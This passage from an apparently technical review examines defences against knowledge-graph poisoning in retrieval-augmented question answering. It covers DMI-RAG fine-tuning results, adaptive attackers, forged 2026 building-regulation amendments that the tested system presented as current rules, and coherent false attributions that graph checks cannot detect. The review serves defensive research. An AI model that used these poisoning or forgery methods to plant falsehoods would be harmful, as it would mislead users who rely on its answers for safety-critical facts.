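A different approach leaves the false facts in the graph and tries to make the model less likely to believe them. Fei, Fei and colleagues, in *DMI-RAG*, a short conference poster, fine-tune the model that writes the answers. (The same team did the work on untrusted links in graph memories.)

The training aims to maximise

J(θ) = I_sem(A; G | Q) + λ · I_struct(G; G⁺ | Q)

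where θ is the model's parameters, Q the question, A the answer, G the clean graph and G⁺ a copy with harmless changes. Each I is a measure of mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another once the question is known, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The model can't compute these quantities directly, so the training uses approximations that never exceed them.

For the first term, the model trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one based on the clean graph and one on a corrupted version, and learns to prefer the answer based on the clean graph. For the second term, it learns to represent a subgraph and a harmlessly changed copy similarly, and a corrupted copy differently. One helper model makes the harmless changes and another makes the corruptions, which become harder as the main model improves.

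The researchers corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the links in Wikidata5M, a large extract from Wikidata. They inserted false links, deleted true ones and changed relations in equal proportions. All the systems used Qwen-7B, a fairly small model. The main measure was the relative drop in exact match:

drop = 1 − (exact match on the corrupted graph) / (exact match on the clean graph)

These are the results on HotpotQA with 30% of links corrupted. ATM is an earlier method that trains a model against misleading text.

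| Method | Exact match, clean | Exact match, corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2% | 19.5% | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| ATM | 43.1% | 30.2% | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

DMI-RAG lost less than half as much accuracy as the next best method and was also the most accurate on the clean graph. With 10% of links corrupted, accuracy fell by 4.2% for DMI-RAG and 12.3% for ATM. Removing the progressively harder corruptions from DMI-RAG's training lowered exact match by 8.3 points, compared with 4.0 for removing the training on pairs of answers and 2.2 for removing the training on graph structure. The harder corruptions may therefore matter more than the training on graph structure.

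Training took about 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Each of the three or four rounds took about 13 hours on 16 A100 GPUs. Answers took 38% longer, which Fei and colleagues call negligible, but the delay might matter to an operator with many users.

The bigger limitation is that the test measured lost accuracy, not attack success. The poster describes an attacker who wants particular wrong answers but doesn't report how often the system gave them. Corruption of 30% of a whole graph may also be easier to withstand than a few well-placed triples like those in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. A model that has learned to cope with scattered errors might still accept a set of paths that nearly all lead to falsehoods, as in the Bachelet example.

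### Attackers who know the defence

He also tested three versions of the graph attack, one aimed at each layer of the defence, after stating what the attacker could know.

With no defence on, all three versions succeeded less often than the ordinary attack, on 12.0%, 0.5% and 8.8% of the poisoned questions compared with 15.7%. The 0.5% for the version aimed at the graph check is misleadingly low, because poison could be prepared for only 32 of the 72 questions and the rest counted as failures.

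With all three defences on, none of the versions succeeded, but the source filter had already removed every injected passage. These results therefore don't show whether an informed attacker could get past the graph check or the answer check.

He then ran the attacks again with only the answer check on. The system refused so often that it answered only 5 of 213 attempts with the ordinary attack. It answered 17 with the version aimed at the answer check, but also 18 with the version aimed at the source filter, which was off, so the increase can't be attributed to knowledge of the answer check. There were also too few answers to measure differences in success. He never tested the graph check alone against the version meant to evade it.

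The attacker in these tests also had only one attempt. The attacker was originally meant to revise the poison using the answer checker's verdicts, but the experiment never supplied them. A real attacker who can query a copy of the defence could keep trying.

Fei and colleagues report that DMI-RAG withstood three types of attacker who had full knowledge of the defence, and give a detection rate of 100% for one type. The claim is hard to assess because they don't say what counts as a detection or give accuracy or attack success for any of the three. Luo and colleagues leave informed attacks on graph-aware defences to future work.

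### What every test should report

None of the defences that He reviewed reported a refusal rate beside its attack success rate. Some gave accuracy under attack, from which a reader can partly infer it. The tests above suggest that a reader needs at least these figures to judge a graph-level defence:

- Attack success with and without the defence, and the definition of success.
- Refusal rates on poisoned and ordinary questions. A large gap between them suggests that the defence is recognising something about the attack.
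- The share of all poisoned questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. Accuracy over answered questions alone made the source filter and answer check together look good, at 84%, when the system had refused 77% of the poisoned questions.
- Accuracy on a clean graph, and on untargeted questions in a poisoned one.
- The number of sound facts and documents that the defence removed, since a small loss of accuracy on one set of questions can hide damage to facts that none of them used.
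- How much poison reached the model through passages, relations and descriptions, counted separately. Counting only passages would have made the source filter seem to block everything.
- Results for every combination of defences, not just each one alone.
- The variation between repeated runs and the smallest effect the test could have detected.
- Results against an informed attacker, along with that attacker's success when the defence is off.
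- The extra time and computation, for building the graph as well as for answering questions.

Testers should also report why the attack failed, because a defence can bring the success rate to zero either by excluding a document that nobody approved or by recognising that the document's claim is false.

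## True updates, consistent falsehoods and missing facts

Consistency is only a proxy for truth, most obviously when the world changes. A true update contradicts older facts in the graph just as poisoned data does, so a check for contradictions will flag both.

### When the rules change

He added three fake notices to the building regulations corpus, each written as a 2026 amendment. The system answered a question about each provision three times using the main index and three times using a larger index of 70 documents, which include genuine amendment booklets.

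| Provision | True value | Value in the fake notice | Scored correct | Scored partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Width of an escape stair | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Guarding at the edge of a roof | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

All 18 answers gave the fake value as the current rule. The scoring marked 10 of them correct because it only checked whether the required values appeared, and those answers mentioned the true value as the old rule. A typical answer gave 800 mm as the stair width in the 2019 edition, then said an amendment had replaced it with 900 mm. Anyone who followed these answers would build a wider stair than required, which would only waste space, but they would also build the roof guarding 100 mm too low.

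A contradiction check should flag all three notices, but it should also flag the genuine 2026 amendment from the source filter test, which the system needed to answer most of the questions about that amendment. If the table of trusted values in He's check covered these provisions, the check would delete the lower guarding but keep the other two false values, because neither breaks a limit. Until someone updated the table, the check would also delete a genuine amendment that lowered the guarding.

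The system confused versions even without an attacker. In a test on 12 September 2026, 18 days before some genuine amendments took effect, it answered questions about editions and dates using the clean indexes. On each of the two indexes that contained the amendments, one in five answers presented a future rule as current. On two questions about which document a value came from, the system never named the right one. These samples are tiny, but a plausible cause of the errors is that neither the chunks nor the descriptions recorded an edition.

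### Dates, governing sources and signatures

A graph can record when each fact applies. Suppose the government really did change the stair width from 800 mm to 900 mm on 1 March. The graph would keep both values, with 800 mm valid until the end of February and 900 mm valid after that. The system would then retrieve the value for the date a question asks about, and the two values would no longer contradict each other.

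Dates resolve conflicts between legitimate versions of a fact, but an attacker can also put a date on a false one. Chen and colleagues dated their false facts to the day of the attack. The system therefore also needs to know which source has the authority to change a fact, and needs proof that an update came from that source. A digital signature can provide this proof. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

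| Check | Genuine amendment, in force | Genuine amendment, not yet in force | Forged amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with older facts | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |
| Validity dates | Uses the new value | Keeps the old value for now | Uses the false value |
| Name of the governing source | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it if the forger copies the name |
| Signature of the governing source | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it |

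Only the signature separates the forgery from the genuine amendments, and only the dates separate the two genuine ones.

He recommends a similar combination, in which the list of approved documents is signed and the table of trusted values also records each value's governing document and starting date. He also recommends that answers name the document, edition and date behind a value. He tested none of this in the thesis, and it would work only in fields with an official publisher, such as a government department that can sign its guidance. Nobody has the authority to settle which techniques a piece of malware uses or who painted an unsigned picture.

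### A falsehood with its own evidence

A false claim can also contradict nothing. Suppose the invented art graph gains an unsigned painting called Grey Quay. Clara Holm painted it, but an attacker wants people to believe Nils Berg did.

| True version | False version |
|---|---|
| (Grey Quay, painted by, Clara Holm) | (Grey Quay, painted by, Nils Berg) |
| (Clara Holm, exhibited at, Spring Salon) | (Nils Berg, exhibited at, Autumn Salon) |
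| (Grey Quay, shown at, Spring Salon) | (Grey Quay, shown at, Autumn Salon) |

Every entity has the right type, both painters were alive at the time, and the schema allows several painters and several exhibitions. Each attribution also has a second path to support it. Swapping Holm with Berg and one salon with the other throughout the graph would produce the same six triples. Any check that uses only the pattern of links must therefore give both versions the same score.

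A real graph would be less evenly balanced. It might link Holm to many other paintings, which would favour the true version, but the attacker can add links to Berg as well. Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, showed how strongly added links can affect rankings on Hetionet, a medical graph with 2.2 million links. They took the gene that TransE ranked least likely to be linked to breast cancer, which started with a single link, and added random, biologically meaningless links from it to other entities. After retraining, the model ranked the gene among the most likely.

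*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021) describes a more selective method, which adds triples that lead a model to infer the false one. For example, if a model has learned that "painter of" is the reverse of "painted by", adding (Nils Berg, painter of, Grey Quay) makes it more confident that Grey Quay was painted by Nils Berg.

In philosophy, coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, faces the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the "alternative systems" objection, that any coherent system of beliefs could have equally coherent but incompatible rivals.

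An operator needs evidence that the attacker could not write, such as a printed catalogue of the Spring Salon, to tell the two versions of Grey Quay's history apart. Counting more sources isn't enough. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) covers methods that choose between conflicting sources by estimating each one's reliability. Some assume that sources don't copy each other, so true values tend to agree and false ones tend to differ. An attacker who writes five matching documents breaks that assumption. Most also assume that a source is equally reliable on every subject, which helps an attacker who contributes accurate facts for months before adding a false one.

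The estimates are also circular. Singleton and Booth (2022) explain in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* that the believability of a fact depends on how trustworthy its sources are, which depends on how believable their facts are. Fake sources that agree with each other could therefore raise one another's ratings.

A language model's own knowledge comes from outside the graph but has large gaps. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a recall of 34% for Wikidata entities with fewer than 20 statements and 47% for those with 50 or more. Its precision was 62% to 69%. About 62% of the sampled entities had fewer than 20 statements, and for these the model would often have nothing to check a claim against.

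### Facts that the graph doesn't have

The closed-world assumption treats any triple missing from the graph as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Large general graphs need the open-world assumption because they are very incomplete. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it.

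A compromise, the local closed-world assumption, treats the graph as complete for a particular entity and relation once it holds at least one value. If the graph lists one painter of Grey Quay, every other painter counts as false. This works well for places of birth, but it favours whichever value is added first, so if the attacker adds Berg before anyone adds Holm, the true attribution will count as false.

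The same care is needed when an outside source neither supports nor contradicts a statement. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) tested whether models could distinguish support, contradiction and a lack of evidence either way. The small Llama 3 8B model labeled 248 of the 310 no-evidence cases as support. Overall accuracy was 65.8% for that model and 89.5% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

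### Why rare and new entities look suspicious

Detectors learn what is normal from the rest of the graph, so a true fact about a little-known entity can look wrong. In *Anomaly Detection and Classification in Knowledge Graphs*, Senaratne, Christen and colleagues (2024) built a detector that records other paths of up to two links between the two entities in a triple and flags unusual combinations. A true fact about a new painter may have no such paths. The detector also flags entities that lack facts common among similar ones. It also flagged a dataset for having eleven creators, when no other had more than five. The researchers stress that an anomaly isn't necessarily an error.

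Embedding scores show a similar bias. Bonner and colleagues had TransE rank candidate genes for each disease. Correct genes with more than 1,000 links ranked about 301st on average and reached the top ten 11.8% of the time, while those with fewer than 200 ranked about 4,354th and reached the top ten 1.2% of the time. For two little-studied diseases, TransE scored many well-connected genes with no recorded link to the disease above genes whose link was in its training data. Scores also rose with link count in four other embedding models and on two other medical graphs.

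Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, found that prediction depends less on an entity's total links than on how many other triples have both the same relation and the same tail. Prediction was worst when there were few such triples. Even a famous entity can therefore have facts that look odd. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) gives the example of Obama and membership of a sports team.

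Both Bonner and Shomer measured how well models predict missing links, so their results suggest which true facts a detector would wrongly flag, but not how many. A detector can have a low overall false-alarm rate and still flag some kinds of true facts much more often than others. Suppose a fifth of a graph's true facts concern sparsely connected entities, and a detector flags those facts five times as often as the rest. If its overall false-alarm rate is 2%, it flags 1.1% of true facts about well-connected entities and 5.6% of those about sparsely connected ones, which account for more than half of the false alarms.

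False alarms harm people who ask about rare subjects and people who add new ones. In Hetionet, breast cancer has 1,159 links, while Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, an eye disease, has 22. Losing ten correct links would hardly affect answers about breast cancer but would remove almost half of the eye disease's links. Testers should therefore report false alarms separately for sparse and well-connected entities. For entities with almost no links, the source of a new fact is probably better evidence than its fit with the graph.

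### Deleting a conflict, keeping it or asking someone

Some conflicts have no single right answer. A film has many actors, and two art historians may honestly attribute Grey Quay to different painters. *SmartMTD* (2017) handles cases like the film by letting the number of true values vary between objects, and by giving each source separate ratings for the values it asserts and the values it rejects. It assumes that a correct set of values exists, so it may not help with the disputed painting.

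An operator who finds a conflict can delete one or both values, keep them with their sources, or send them to a person.

| Choice | If one value is poison | If both are legitimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Works only if the system removes the right value | Loses a legitimate value | Losses that are hard to notice |
| Keep both with sources | The poison can still reach the model | Keeps both | The model or user has to judge |
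| Send to a person | Works if the reviewer has independent evidence | The reviewer can keep both | Staff time and delay |

Deletion makes most sense in a very noisy graph. In *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection innoisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020), annotators checked the triples that a detector had scored lowest in a graph extracted from text and found only about 8% of them correct, so deleting them would have removed far more errors than facts. In a mostly correct graph, deleting the flagged triples could easily remove more facts than errors. Any fixed rule also has a predictable weakness, since deleting the older value helps forged updates and deleting the newer one blocks genuine updates.

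Keeping both values preserves the evidence, but the model may choose the false one. It did so in the amendment cases, and often did so with GRAGPoison's texts even when labels marked them as less trustworthy. It would be safer to show the user both values and their sources without letting the model choose between them. That suits a disputed attribution, but not a case where the user needs a single value, such as a builder who needs a stair width.

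Human review suits conflicts like the stair width, where a mistake is dangerous and the reviewer can consult an official source. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* calls manual validation of large graphs impractical, so the operator has to choose which conflicts to send to reviewers. The model's confidence is a poor basis for that choice. When He had the model rate its answers from 1 to 5, those rated 5 were correct 91% of the time on a clean index but only 62% on a poisoned one. The model rated three quarters of its answers 5 on the poisoned index.

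Choosing what to review by importance is also difficult. The benchmark by He classed 93 of its 150 questions as matters of life safety, so reviewers would still have most of the work. A second, blind rating of importance matched the first on only 91 questions.

The system also has to answer questions before reviewers resolve a conflict. For official rules, it can keep using the old value until the new one takes effect, which gives reviewers time if the publisher announces changes in advance. For a painting whose attribution is disputed, it can give both attributions and say that the question is open.
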